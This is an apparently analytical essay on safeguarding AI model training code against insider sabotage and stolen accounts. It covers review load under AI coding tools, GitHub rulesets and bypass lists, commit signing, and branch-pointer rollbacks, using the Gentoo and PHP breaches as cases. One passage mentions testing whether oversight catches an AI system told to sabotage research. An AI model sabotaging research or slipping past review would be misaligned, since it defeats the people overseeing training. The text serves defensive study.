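Reviewers could work out what the code in these experiments ought to do; they knew, for example, that it shouldn't log a password. This is harder with training code, because the link between a line of code and its effect on the model is much less direct. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that auditors question AI developers about their own work, but even they don't expect developers to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour. They warn that a flaw that reaches a trained model is costly to fix and may be impossible to detect.

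Unlike ordinary code, the data filter has no single right answer for a test to check against. One engineer might drop pages on which 30% of the lines repeat, another might set the threshold at 40%, and both could defend their choice. A harmful choice may show up weeks later as a slight weakness in the finished model, which could have a dozen other causes. A reviewer can therefore read the filter's thirty lines of code correctly and still not know what the model will learn.

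The reviewer can judge the filter's output more easily than its eventual effect. If the build pipeline ran the filter on a fixed sample of pages and attached the results to the pull request, the reviewer could look at twenty pages it kept and twenty it removed. A reversed condition would be obvious. A threshold that removed one kind of page would also be easier to spot, provided the sample contained enough of those pages. The script that produces the results needs the same review as the filter, or its author could make it omit some results.

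Configuration is also harder to review because the diff may not show what a changed value does. If the filter's threshold changes from 0.30 to 0.03, the pull request shows the line and a few of its neighbours, but the meaning of the number depends on code in a different file, and another setting may override it. One person who missed the MD5 flaw in the 2022 experiment explained, "I was expecting that this could be configured in another part of the software." Programs also often generate long configuration files, in which one important line can sit among hundreds of routine ones. Shorter files with a comment and a permitted range for each value help, as does a job that lists every setting a training run would actually use, before and after the change.

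A reviewer may see a change to training data as a single line with a new checksum or storage location, which reveals almost nothing about the data. Reading the data itself is rarely practical. At 30 seconds each, 100,000 training examples would take 833 hours to read. If 250 of them were harmful and a reviewer read 200 at random, she would have about a 39% chance of seeing at least one, and she would still have to recognise it as harmful.

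Comparing versions improves those odds. Suppose the latest update added 2,000 examples, including all 250 harmful ones. A random sample of 200 additions would contain about 25 harmful examples. So the team's pipeline should list what each update adds and removes, and reviewers should sample from that list rather than from the whole dataset.

### Review under a growing load

The volunteers in the experiments had one change to review, but a working engineer may have several a day, and AI coding tools are increasing that number. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

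The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The 564 developers who were active in at least three months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

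| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests that the company merged | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. They claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality, so the company may still have lost something by reviewing less.

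Neither measure is good evidence of what reviewers catch. A steady merge rate could mean that the code stayed good, or that approval became easier to get. A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault and traces it to a particular change, so reverts would not reveal a slow decline in code quality or sabotage that went unnoticed. Nobody tested this company's reviewers with planted flaws, so the share they would have found is unknown.

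In the study, reviewers wrote about as many commented reviews as before, roughly three a month for the median reviewer, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without commenting may still have read the code, since good code may need no comment. But a host that requires one approval accepts a silent one. Under a strict two-party rule, reviewers would probably have silently approved the pull requests that went without human review, and the company's records would have overstated how well it reviewed code.

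Repositories for AI software show a similar trend. Bodkin and colleagues examined public repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, and compared early 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. Where they detected no AI use, the share of merged pull requests reviewed by someone other than the author stayed at about 80%, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the rate fell to 36%. Part of the fall may come from wordier code rather than less attention, but a team that tracked only whether a review took place would have missed the change.

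Human review rates were lowest for 42 accounts that used automation to merge at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. The share of their work reviewed by a human fell from about half to less than 30%, or to about 40% counting only repositories that stayed active throughout. *On Autopilot?* (2026) suggests that smaller contributors' work also gets little review. It compared open-source pull requests by people, by AI tools and by the two together, and found that most of the joint ones closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got joint work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than even core members did.

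Public repositories may differ from the private ones where companies train their largest models. Still, Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

To manage the review load, He and colleagues suggest that teams set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any output target, and decide in advance which pull requests can be merged without human review. An AI developer might exempt documentation, but should still require human review of changes to data filters, training configuration, system prompts and the pipeline's own job files.

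Bodkin and colleagues propose audits to check whether people understand the work they accept. Independent auditors pick a piece of work and question those responsible at short notice, without letting them use AI to answer. A modest number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If only 5% would fail, the auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. The proposal concerns whoever directed the work and accepted its results, but a team could put similar questions to the approvers of randomly chosen pull requests.

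A team could also measure its catch rate directly. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for testing whether a company's oversight would catch an AI system told to sabotage research. The same approach would work for human reviewers. With management's agreement, someone would plant flaws in a few pull requests, count how many the reviewers found, and remove the rest before any training run used them. The team could then replace the invented 60% with the measured rate.

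### Deterrence and the record

Even a reviewer who misses four in five harmful changes makes an insider's task harder. Each change has to get past someone who knows the code, which rules out crude sabotage. An insider who needs several changes also risks being caught each time. If reviewers catch 21% of harmful changes, the chance that five all pass is 0.79⁵, or 31%. This repeated risk helps only if someone investigates the change that fails review.

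A malicious engineer may fear exposure more than a failed attempt, because she could lose her job and face prosecution. Required review may also protect an engineer under pressure, who can truthfully tell a blackmailer that she can't make the change alone. It deters a thief using an engineer's account much less, because the record will show the engineer's name. It doesn't deter honest mistakes, although an engineer may check her work more carefully when she knows a colleague will read it.

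Approvers may be more careful too when their names are on the record. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. That supports recording approvals under individual names rather than a shared team account. None of these studies measured whether required review deters insiders, so the argument that it does rests mostly on reasoning about insiders' incentives.

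The value of the pull request record is easier to see. Suppose the team discovers in November that its model handles one subject strangely, and traces the fault to a filter merged in March. The pull request shows the exact lines, who proposed them, who approved them and their discussion. The team can interview both people, recheck everything else either of them wrote or approved, and work out which checkpoints came before the change. Without a required pull request, the team would have only the commit and the unverified name on it.

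According to an early draft of SLSA's source requirements, an attacker would have to compromise two members' accounts and couldn't destroy the evidence of the change without further attacks. The second protection disappears if one person can delete the evidence. SLSA therefore recommends that removing anything from a repository's history should require an administrator and at least one other trusted person.

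## Administrators who can change the rules

A rule requiring review protects the main branch only while the rule is on. Yelgundhalli and colleagues put this first among the shortcomings they find in how code hosts handle policy. One privileged user can suspend a rule, make a change that the rule would have blocked, and restore the rule, after which the settings look the same as before.

They add that such a user evades detection, which seems slightly too strong for GitHub today. According to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization*, each ruleset has a history of changes, so someone who opened it could see that the rule had been off for ten minutes. But the history covers only the last 180 days. When the team in the earlier example traced a fault in November to a filter merged in March, the history would no longer have shown whether somebody had suspended the rule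 in March. The team could download each version before it expires, but the downloaded file leaves out the bypass list, so they would have to record separately who was allowed to ignore the rule.

### Who can edit a rule

GitHub customers can set rules for a repository, an organisation, or an enterprise, which is an account that groups several organisations. The table draws on GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository*, *Managing code rulesets for repositories in your enterprise*, and the organisation-level page.

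| Level | Who can change the rules | What the rules can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Repository administrators, and anyone whose custom role includes permission to edit repository rules | One repository |
| Organisation | Organisation owners, and anyone with a specific permission to manage the organisation's rulesets | Some or all of the organisation's repositories |
| Enterprise | Enterprise owners | Repositories across the enterprise's organisations |

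The team's list of people who can alter its model should therefore include anyone with such a custom role.

Setting a rule at the organisation level prevents people who administer only the repository from changing it. GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository* explains that nobody can edit an organisation's ruleset from the repository's settings. Where several rulesets cover the same branch, GitHub applies the strictest version of each rule, according to *About rulesets*. If the organisation requires two approvals and a repository administrator adds a rule that requires one, a change still needs two. This layering partly addresses Yelgundhalli and colleagues' complaint that code hosts don't let anyone extend a policy without also being able to override it.

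It doesn't constrain the organisation's owners, who can edit the higher rule. Owners of the enterprise are in a similar position one level up.

Some people with no role on the code host can get around its rules. Most large companies have their staff sign in through a central identity system. An administrator of that system who can reset an owner's login or register a new phone for her can sign in as her. A company can require two people to approve a reset for any of the few accounts that can edit rules, and notify the account's holder through a separate channel.

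If the company runs its own code host, the server's administrators control both the software that enforces the rules and the database that stores them. Yelgundhalli and colleagues point out that developers have to trust the host's administrators, whether they work for a public service or the developers' own employer. Self-hosting therefore moves that trust to different people. The attack on PHP's server shows why that trust matters. The two malicious commits appeared under the names of two maintainers, and other contributors caught them only because they didn't understand the changes. The people who run the server should at least not also write the training code, and someone else should review what they do on the server.

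### Exceptions to the rules

Rules often already exempt administrators, who then don't need to edit them. GitHub's *About protected branches* states that the restrictions in its older branch protection don't apply by default to repository administrators or to custom roles with permission to bypass them. In the team of 20, each of the three administrators could merge a data filter without review and without changing any setting. The setting "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" removes the exemption for administrators and, according to GitHub's *Bypass branch protections with a new permission* (2022), for the custom roles too.

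For years GitHub's web editor also let administrators save a file directly to a protected branch without telling them that they were breaking a rule. The editor now proposes a new branch and warns anyone who still chooses to save to the protected one (GitHub, 2023). The warning should prevent some mistakes, but a malicious administrator can ignore it.

Rulesets replace the automatic exemption with a bypass list. Administrators must follow the rules unless the list includes them. The list can also include organisation owners, teams, apps, and everyone with the Maintain or Write role. Adding the Write role would exempt all 20 members of the team, so the list deserves as much attention as the rules.

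In May 2026 GitHub began allowing individual users on a repository ruleset's bypass list. Before that, some customers had created one-member teams to get the same result. A named person is easier to notice on the list than a team whose membership changes, but the name may stay there after that person changes jobs. Reviewing the list whenever someone changes jobs would catch this.

The same update lets repository administrators rename a branch covered by organisation or enterprise rules if all those rules also cover the new name. The branch stays protected, but a training job may read from a branch called main, so a rename can change what the job reads. Organisations can switch the feature off, which seems sensible for a repository used to train a model.

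Someone on the bypass list can have a permanent exemption or one that works only through pull requests. In the second case, she must open a pull request but can merge it without meeting the other rules. Her colleagues can see what she did, but only afterwards. Kaschimer's *GitHub Branch Protection Rules vs. Rulesets* recommends this arrangement for organisation owners in a sample ruleset it calls production-ready. The arrangement keeps a good record but still lets one owner put unreviewed code into main.

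GitHub can require a second person to approve exceptions to push rules, which block any push, to any branch, that contains files with a certain path, type or size. An AI team could use a push rule to protect the job files of its build pipeline. GitHub's *Push rule delegated bypass and custom property regex support are generally available* (April 2025) announced delegated bypass, in which an engineer requests an exception and designated reviewers approve or refuse it. Requests expire after seven days. GitHub offers this process for push rules, so it doesn't help with the rule that requires review on main. Anyone who can edit the ruleset can also change the reviewers.

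GitHub's "exempt" status, introduced in September 2025, deserves the most suspicion of the exceptions because it lets an actor skip the rules silently. An ordinary bypass is a deliberate act, which GitHub compares to breaking glass in an emergency, and it leaves prominent signals in the records. GitHub intends exemptions for trusted automation and large migrations, where thousands of warnings would bury the useful ones. But a customer can exempt a whole role or team as well as an app, and exempting administrators would bring back the old default without the warning. A team can avoid this by exempting only apps, giving each exemption an end date, and requiring review for changes to the app's code.

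In August 2026 GitHub introduced a tool that converts older branch protection into rulesets. The German trade article *GitHub Rulesets* warns that forgotten exceptions can carry over with the rules. The conversion is a good time to ask why each exception exists.

Administrators can also change who counts as a reviewer. Since September 2026, they have been able to let GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, approve pull requests, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default, and customers can set it at repository, organisation or enterprise level. A team that relies on two people to check changes should set it at a level that its repository administrators can't change.

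### Does any code host require two people?

No major code host appears to require two people for an ordinary edit to a branch rule. Yelgundhalli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that customers could not set such a requirement. GitHub's later changes to bypasses don't add that option, and one person can edit and save a ruleset at any of the three levels.

GitHub has a process for requiring a second approval, called delegated bypass. In April 2025 it announced a preview that extends this process to deleting a repository or changing who can see it. A similar process for rule changes would directly address the weakness that Yelgundhalli and colleagues describe. Their own system, gittuf, already addresses it.

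GitLab's basic settings have the same weakness. Maintainers and owners of a project can change its protected branches, group owners can set rules for the projects below them, and administrators of a self-hosted installation have authority over both. GitLab's most expensive tier lets a company keep approval policies in a file in a separate project, where each edit can go through a reviewed merge request. This can create a two-person rule for policy changes, as long as no single owner can remove the separate project's protection or disconnect it.

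### One password at Gentoo

In 2018, an attacker got into the account of an administrator of the GitHub organisation for Gentoo, a version of Linux maintained largely by volunteers. Gentoo's *Project:Infrastructure/Incident reports/2018-06-28 Github* (2018) reports that somebody had been probing various accounts since April. On 28 June, at 20:19 UTC, the attacker entered one wrong password for the administrator's account and then the right one. The administrator's passwords apparently followed a pattern, so a leak from one website made the others easy to guess.

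Six minutes later the attacker had created a second account with administrative access and begun removing Gentoo's developers. The first malicious commit followed at 20:34. Later commits, in three repositories, included commands meant to delete users' files, though Gentoo thinks technical safeguards made them unlikely to run. GitHub froze the organisation at 21:28, 69 minutes after the break-in. The freeze didn't block Git access, so people could still download the malicious versions until Gentoo overwrote them the next morning.

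Gentoo couldn't use GitHub for about five days. Its past pull requests were closed and disconnected from their original commits, which damaged the record of who had proposed and discussed each change.

The Gentoo break-in could easily have been worse. When the attacker removed the developers, each of them got an email, and someone noticed within ten minutes of the break-in. Gentoo concluded that a quieter attacker would probably have gone unnoticed for longer. Gentoo also kept its main repositories on its own servers and used GitHub mostly for copies, so it had clean versions to restore, though one of the three affected repositories existed only on GitHub.

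A rule requiring review would not have stopped the attacker, who had the power to remove it. A second login factor probably would have stopped the attack, and Gentoo has since made one compulsory for joining its GitHub organisation. It also planned to reduce the number of owners, keep offline copies of its settings and remove inactive people sooner. Having fewer owners leaves fewer passwords to guess, but any remaining owner could still do the same damage on purpose. Yelgundhalli and colleagues argue that requiring several administrators to agree would have contained the attack.

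### Roles for the team of 20

The team can get much of that protection with GitHub's existing settings by giving control of the rules to people who can't write code in the repository. In the table, two members of the company's security group, who are not among the 20, become rule managers. They receive only the permission to manage the organisation's rulesets, because ownership would also give them access to every repository.

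| Role | Who holds it | Can they write to the repository? | Can they change the rule on main? | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | All 20, through everyday accounts | Yes | No | A colleague approves each change |
| Repository administrator | The same 3 as before, through separate accounts and for an hour at a time | Yes, but the organisation's rules bind them | No | Another person approves each hour of access |
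| Rule manager | 2 people from the security group | No | Yes | They need an engineer to exploit a change |
| Identity administrator | IT staff outside the team | No | Not directly | Two people approve resets for sensitive accounts |
| Owner | Nobody in daily work; two people together in an emergency | Yes | Yes | Each needs the other to sign in |

The ruleset has to be set at organisation level, with no administrators on its bypass list. An engineer who is also a repository administrator then can't remove the review requirement, even if she uses both her accounts. A rule manager can still remove it, but has no change to merge.

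Repository administrators have other powers that the team should restrict. An administrator who can give anyone write access could add an account that she controls and use it to approve her own work. The company can prevent this by taking the list of accounts from its staff directory and letting only a separate group add people. GitHub's *Setting permissions for deleting or transferring repositories* explains how organisation owners can also stop members from deleting or transferring repositories. If the ruleset selects repositories by name, the team should block renaming too, so that the repository stays under the rule.

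Rule managers may still cause harm without meaning to. An engineer can tell an honest, helpful rule manager that a release is broken and ask for the rule to be turned off for ten minutes. Two people are then involved, but only the engineer knows what is going into main. The rule manager should therefore ask to see the change, have someone review it, and tell the whole team when the rule is turned off and when it is turned back on.

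Time limits, like separate accounts, mainly help against theft. If an administrator needs her powers for two hours a month, they are active for 24 hours a year, or about 0.3% of the time. A thief who steals her session at a random moment will probably get only an ordinary engineer's access. Time limits do little against a malicious administrator, who can wait until her powers are next active or request them. Requiring approval for each request helps more, if the approver asks what the access is for.

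### Emergency access

Somebody must be able to act when the identity system fails or both rule managers are away. Companies usually keep an owner account for this, often called a break-glass account, that nobody uses day to day. To prevent one person from opening it alone, the company should give the password to one person and the security key that supplies the second login factor to a colleague in another department. Nash and Poland's payment device divides control in the same way, between one officer from each of two groups.

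If the company has only one account of this kind, it is locked out whenever either of the two people is unreachable. Suppose, for illustration, that each person is unreachable 10% of the time, independently of the others. The company then can't open the account 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. Adding a second account with two different people reduces the chance of being locked out of both to 0.19², or about 4%, without giving any one person more power.

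Account recovery needs the same care as the account itself. If the person with the password also keeps the recovery codes, she can sign in without the colleague who holds the key, so he should keep the codes too. He should also watch the session, because once she has signed in she could register a second key of her own. After the emergency, they both check the list of registered keys, restore the branch rules from a saved copy and write down what they did. Someone who wasn't involved then compares what they wrote with the host's records.

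### A team of three

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe train a small model together. If one of them were only an administrator and never wrote code, they would lose a third of their programmers, and nobody could review changes while either engineer was on holiday. In practice, all three will write code, approve changes and share the administration.

They can still avoid having an administrator in daily work if all three use accounts with the Write role. They also create three owner accounts, and each person knows the password to one and keeps the security key to another. Ben has the key to Ana's account, Chloe has the key to Ben's, and Ana has the key to Chloe's. Opening an owner account therefore takes two people, and any two of them can open one. With the same 10% chance that each is unreachable, at least two would be available 97% of the time. They can set one rule for all their repositories,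 since GitHub (2025) opened organisation-level rulesets to its cheaper Team plan in June 2025.

| Task | Who does it | Check that stands in for a separate role |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change to main | One person writes it and another approves it | None needed |
| Change to the branch rules | Any two, through an owner account | The third person compares the new rules with the old ones |
| Urgent repair when nobody else answers | One person, who goes back to an earlier approved version | The others read what happened the next day |
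| Start of a long training run | Someone who didn't write the latest change | They look for anything in main that lacks an approval |
| Monthly check of the rules | An outside adviser with read access | The adviser keeps their own copy of what the rules should be |

The outside adviser can check the rules because anyone with read access to a GitHub repository can see its active rulesets. A friend at another company or a technically minded investor could do this in a few minutes. The adviser would miss a rule that someone suspended and restored between two checks, so this approach works best when the team also sends its logs somewhere that none of the three can edit alone.

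The check before a training run is worthwhile because a faulty data filter is still easy to undo then. A faulty system prompt reaches users much sooner, so under the rules in the table, a person acting alone may only restore a version that two people have approved.

With the earlier invented figures, a 0.5% yearly chance for each person and review that catches 60% of harmful changes, the arrangement would reduce the team's risk from 1.5% to 0.6%:

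- Three administrators who can each act alone: 1 − 0.995³ = 1.5%
- One administrator who can: 0.5% + 0.995 × (0.4 × 0.995% + 0.0025%) = 0.9%
- None who can: 0.4 × 1.485% + 0.0075% = 0.6%

If the reviewers caught only 21%, as in the experiment with the unchecked number, the last figure would be 1.2%. The ring of keys would then achieve little until the three read each other's code more carefully. Collusion and shared pressure may also be more likely in a group this small, particularly if they are friends or founders with the same debts.

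### What separation costs

Repairs take longer. If Ana finds at three in the morning that a new system prompt makes the model insult people, she has to wake a colleague before she can merge a correction. If each of her two colleagues answers half the time, she will reach neither one night in four. A larger team can pay people to be on call. Going back to an approved version helps teams of either size, but it fails when the earlier version has the same fault or no longer works with the rest of the system.

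Lock-out is rarer and harder to recover from. A team that removes its last administrator, or loses both security keys, may need the code host's support staff to restore access, and they have good reason to act slowly when a stranger claims to own an account. A rehearsal twice a year would show whether the keys still work and their holders are still employed there.

Branch protection can also break automation. *Why Dependabot auto-merge fails on protected branches (and how to fix it)* (Claerhout, 2026) describes a workflow that approves small software updates and then tries to merge them. The approval succeeds, but the merge fails if the branch accepts pushes only from a list of named people and apps. The built-in identity that runs the workflow isn't an app that a customer can install, so nobody can add it to the list. A separate app with permission to do only this job is safer than running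 the workflow with an administrator's credentials, which would give the program far more power than it needs. The team should also ask whether it wants a program to supply the approval at all.

These burdens can drive people back to exceptions, so the team should count how often it uses them. GitHub made a dashboard of rule failures and bypasses generally available on 25 August 2026. The German trade article *GitHub legt Regel-Bypässe auf den Prüfungstisch* points out that a bypass may be a necessary repair, or a sign that people can't or won't use the normal route, so it isn't proof of misconduct. If the team of 20 bypasses review every Friday afternoon, it probably needs another reviewer on Fridays. The count may miss actors marked "exempt", who skip the rules silently, so the team has to check the list of exempt actors by hand.

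## What a signed commit proves

A code host's rules control which changes enter the main branch, but they don't establish who wrote a commit, and the author field can hold any name. A valid cryptographic signature is strong evidence that someone used a particular key, but it provides no evidence that the change is safe. This limitation matters most when the signer is an insider.

### What Git hashes and what the key signs

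An engineer who signs her commits has a pair of keys. She makes signatures with the private key, which she keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check them. Ginesin (2026), in *Git Hash Chain Malleability*, explains how the signature fits into a commit. For the data filter, the steps are:

1. Git writes out the commit's text: the identifier of a snapshot of all the files, the parents' identifiers, the author, the committer (whoever recorded the commit, usually the author) and the message.
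2. Her signing program computes a signature from that text and her private key.
3. Git inserts the signature into the commit.
4. Git computes the commit's hash from the whole result, including the signature.

A verifier removes the signature from the commit and uses the public key to test whether it matches the remaining text. Changing one character of the filter changes the snapshot's identifier, so the test fails. The signature covers every file in the snapshot, although the engineer probably looked only at her own thirty lines.

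GitHub also checks whose key it is. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, a commit signed with GPG or SSH, the two most common key types, gets a "Verified" badge if the signature matches a public key that a user has added to their account. According to an older GitHub help page, a GPG key must also not have expired or been revoked, and the committer's email address must belong to both the key and the account.

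These checks concern the committer. The signature covers the author's name but doesn't prove that the named author wrote or approved the commit. An engineer who applies a colleague's patch can properly name the colleague as author and sign with her own key, but a dishonest engineer can also name a colleague without their consent. If the colleague has turned on vigilant mode, GitHub labels the commit "Partially verified", because the signature "doesn't guarantee the consent of the author". Otherwise the commit gets the ordinary "Verified" badge. A branch that requires signed commits accepts commits with either label, so all 20 members of the team should turn on vigilant mode, and an investigator should rely on the signing key rather than the author's name.

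Ginesin found that someone without the private key can produce a second copy of a signed commit with the same content, a valid signature and a different identifier. This is possible because the identifier is a hash computed after signing, so it covers the signature, and many signatures can be written in more than one valid form. GitHub marks both copies as verified. This doesn't let anyone alter the filter, and a training job that fetches the original commit by its full identifier still gets the right one. But a team that blocks a malicious commit by its identifier could miss the copy. Blocking the snapshot's identifier, which is the same in both, avoids this.

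### Whom the verifier has to trust

| How the engineer signs | What the signature points to | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key stored on her computer | A key registered as hers | Her, to keep the key safe, and whoever registered it |
| Long-lived key in a hardware device | A key registered as hers | Whoever registered it, the device's maker, and her, to keep the device |
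| Gitsign | An online identity, such as a work email address | The login provider and Sigstore's certificate and log services |
| Merging or editing on GitHub's website | GitHub | GitHub, for both the content and the user's identity |

Malware can copy a signing key stored as an ordinary file, and the thief can use it until someone revokes it. Colleagues may also share a key. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, examined 32,192 cases in which one apparently personal key had signed for two names that an existing database treated as different people. In 72% of them, he found nothing to suggest that the names belonged to the same person and concluded that two people were sharing a key. In some of these cases, one person may instead have signed a colleague's patch.

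A hardware device makes the signature internally, so malware can't copy the private key. Malware may still be able to request signatures while the device is plugged in, so the device should require a touch for each one. The touch doesn't show the engineer what she is signing. A company that relies on these devices should issue them and register their keys itself, since a signature often doesn't show where its key is stored.

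With Gitsign, a tool from the open-source project Sigstore, the engineer has no permanent key to protect. Sigstore's *Gitsign* describes how she logs in through her browser with a provider such as Google or GitHub when she commits. A service called Fulcio then issues a certificate that links her identity to a temporary key and expires after about ten minutes. Gitsign signs the commit and records the details in a log called Rekor. According to Gitsign's *Verification*, the verifier later recomputes the commit's checksum, compares it with the signature and certificate, and confirms the log entry. The verifier ignores the certificate's expiry.

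Git's own verification command doesn't check who signed a Gitsign commit, so Sigstore recommends a separate command that takes the expected identity. Gitsign can also compare the committer's email address with the login, but only if the team turns this on. GitHub doesn't recognise Sigstore's certificates and shows these commits as unverified. A team that uses Gitsign would therefore have to check signatures in its build pipeline instead of using GitHub's rule.

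When an engineer merges a pull request on the website, GitHub creates the merge commit and signs it with its own key. Afzali, Torres-Arias and colleagues criticise this kind of service in *Towards adding verifiability to web-based Git repositories* because the server creates users' commits and they can't sign them themselves. Of the 5.87 billion public commits that Mockus studied, 17.6% had a signature. GitHub's web key had signed for 30.4 million author names, while only 0.74% of authors had signed with a personal key. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found verified signatures on 10% of commits in 60 repositories, which included machine-learning packages.

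How a team merges also affects whose signatures survive. An ordinary merge keeps the engineer's signed commits in main's history. A squash merge on the website replaces them with one new commit made by GitHub, and a rebase merge creates modified copies that GitHub can't sign for her. A team that wants personal signatures on its training code should use ordinary merges.

### An insider with a valid key

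Suppose one of the 17 engineers has taken money to weaken the model. She adds a condition to the data filter that lets a set of harmful pages through, and signs the commit with her own registered hardware key. GitHub correctly marks the commit as verified, because a valid signature proves only that the holder of the key signed this content.

| What someone might wrongly conclude | Why it doesn't follow | What would support it |
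|---|---|---|
| Someone else approved the change | Only one key made the signature, and a "Reviewed by" line in the message is text that she typed | An approval from a colleague's own account |
| The change is harmless | The calculation works the same way for any content | Careful review and tests of the filter's output |
| She acted freely | A key works equally well for someone who is being blackmailed | An investigation; no technical check can settle this |
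| Main should point to this commit | The signed text doesn't name a branch | Branch rules, or a signed log of branch updates |

GitHub has separate rules for requiring signed commits and requiring review. If the team turned on only the signature rule, the engineer could sign the commit containing her harmful filter and push it straight to main.

### Branch pointers have no signature

Signing every commit still leaves the branch's pointer unsigned. Torres-Arias, Ammula and colleagues showed in *On omitting commits and committing omissions* (2016) that someone with write access could therefore mislead developers without altering or signing any commit. They tested this on a standard Git server and on services including GitHub and GitLab.

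Suppose the team fixes a fault in its data filter on Monday. That night somebody moves main back to the commit before the fix, and on Tuesday a training run starts with the faulty filter. Every commit on main still has a valid signature, because the move dropped the fix without changing the commits that remain. Torres-Arias and colleagues call this a rollback. They call it a teleport when somebody moves main to a commit on another branch, such as an untested experiment that an honest colleague signed weeks ago.

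Signed tags, which mark releases, have the same weakness. If someone points the tag name for release 1.1 to the signed tag for release 1.0, Git's verification command still succeeds.

Moving a pointer is useful to an insider who doesn't want to be linked to the damage. Torres-Arias and colleagues assume that such an insider may be unwilling to sign tampered files with her own key, and point out that moving a pointer doesn't require her to.

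Writing the branch's name into each signed commit would stop some teleports, in which an attacker points a branch at a commit from another branch. It wouldn't stop an attacker from rolling main back to an older commit, since that commit did belong to main. Git also offers push certificates, which are signed statements of where a developer moved a pointer, but Torres-Arias and colleagues found that projects rarely used them because someone has to collect and check them separately.

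By default, GitHub's rulesets block deletion of a protected branch and force pushes, which can move the branch backwards or onto unrelated history. These rules depend on the host and its administrators, so before an expensive training run, a second person should compare the commit's full identifier with that of the latest approved merge.

### Two false typo fixes at PHP

On 28 March 2021, PHP's Git server received two malicious commits under the names of Rasmus Lerdorf, the project's founder, and Nikita Popov, one of its main maintainers. Neither had made them, according to PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net* (2021). PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) reports that the attacker described the changes as typo fixes. The commits contained a backdoor that would have let the attacker run code on any web server that used the altered version.

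After the first commit, the project revoked Lerdorf's access, although anyone with write access could have used his name. It then suspected that the attacker had broken into the server, which is also the explanation given in SLSA's example. Nine days after the attack, the project withdrew that explanation. Its logs showed that someone had pushed both commits with passwords, through a route that bypassed the usual key-based login. The passwords may have come from a leaked user database.

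Required signatures would probably have stopped an attacker who had only the passwords, as long as a password wasn't enough to register a new signing key. If the attacker had controlled the server, as the project first thought, they could have turned off the signature check. Developers would then have noticed only by checking signatures on their own machines.

Signatures would not have stopped a real maintainer who wanted to add the backdoor. He could have signed the same "typo fix" and passed the check, and the project would still have depended on the contributors who read the change and questioned it. PHP's remedies dealt more directly with stolen passwords. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Compromise of PHP’s development team self-hosted Git server* says that the project moved write access to its GitHub organisation and began requiring two-factor login for members.

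### Who registers and revokes keys

A signature is only as reliable as the list that matches keys to people. Yelgundhalli and colleagues note that Git has no way to distribute or manage such a list. Slides from the 2026 FOSDEM conference on open-source software suggest asking the developer directly, meeting in person to exchange keys, or relying on a central authority.

GitHub users add GPG and SSH keys to their own accounts, with no limit on the number of SSH signing keys. Someone who takes over an engineer's account may therefore be able to register a new key and sign as her. Users can also use the same SSH key for logging in and for signing, so a thief who copies it can do both. With S/MIME, the third type that GitHub accepts, an organisation issues the certificates and the engineer doesn't upload anything, so whoever runs the certificate system can create a valid signer.

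The team of 20 could keep its own list of approved keys and have its build pipeline check commits against it. Adding a key should take two people, one of whom confirms the request with the engineer in person or by video. Any one team member should be able to revoke a key immediately, since a delay may let a thief keep signing commits, while a mistaken revocation only sets an engineer back an hour.

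Revoking a signing key doesn't remove the "Verified" badge from commits GitHub has already verified. Under the policy in GitHub's *Improved verification of historic git commit signatures* (2022), those commits kept their verified status unless the key was revoked because it had been compromised. In *Persistent commit signature verification is generally available* (2024), GitHub announced that it now checks a signature once, when it receives the commit, and keeps the result permanently. The current documentation mentions no exception for stolen keys.

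Commits stay verified on GitHub after an engineer leaves or replaces a key. This makes sense for the engineer's own commits, but a thief's commits stay verified too. If someone steals an engineer's key on 10 June, the thief can date a commit 1 June, because the date comes from the signer's computer. GitHub also records when it verified the signature, and the thief can't backdate that record. The team should therefore recheck everything signed with that key that GitHub first verified on or after 10 June, whatever the commit's date.

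### Attribution and deterrence

Signatures help most when somebody is pretending to be an insider. Ginesin cites the attack on trivy-action, a tool for running security scans on GitHub, in which investigators could tell malicious commits from the originals because the malicious ones didn't have valid signatures.

The running example gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose that of each person's 0.5% yearly chance of trouble, 0.2 percentage points come from thieves who get a login but no signing key and can't register one. Required signatures would then cut the chance for each of the 17 engineers to 0.3%. The chance for the three administrators would stay the same, because a thief with an administrator's login could turn the rule off. With reviewers who catch 60% of harmful changes, the yearly risk becomes

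1.49% + 0.985 × (0.4 × 4.86% + 0.12%) = 3.5%,

down from 4.9%. The whole reduction comes from stopping thieves.

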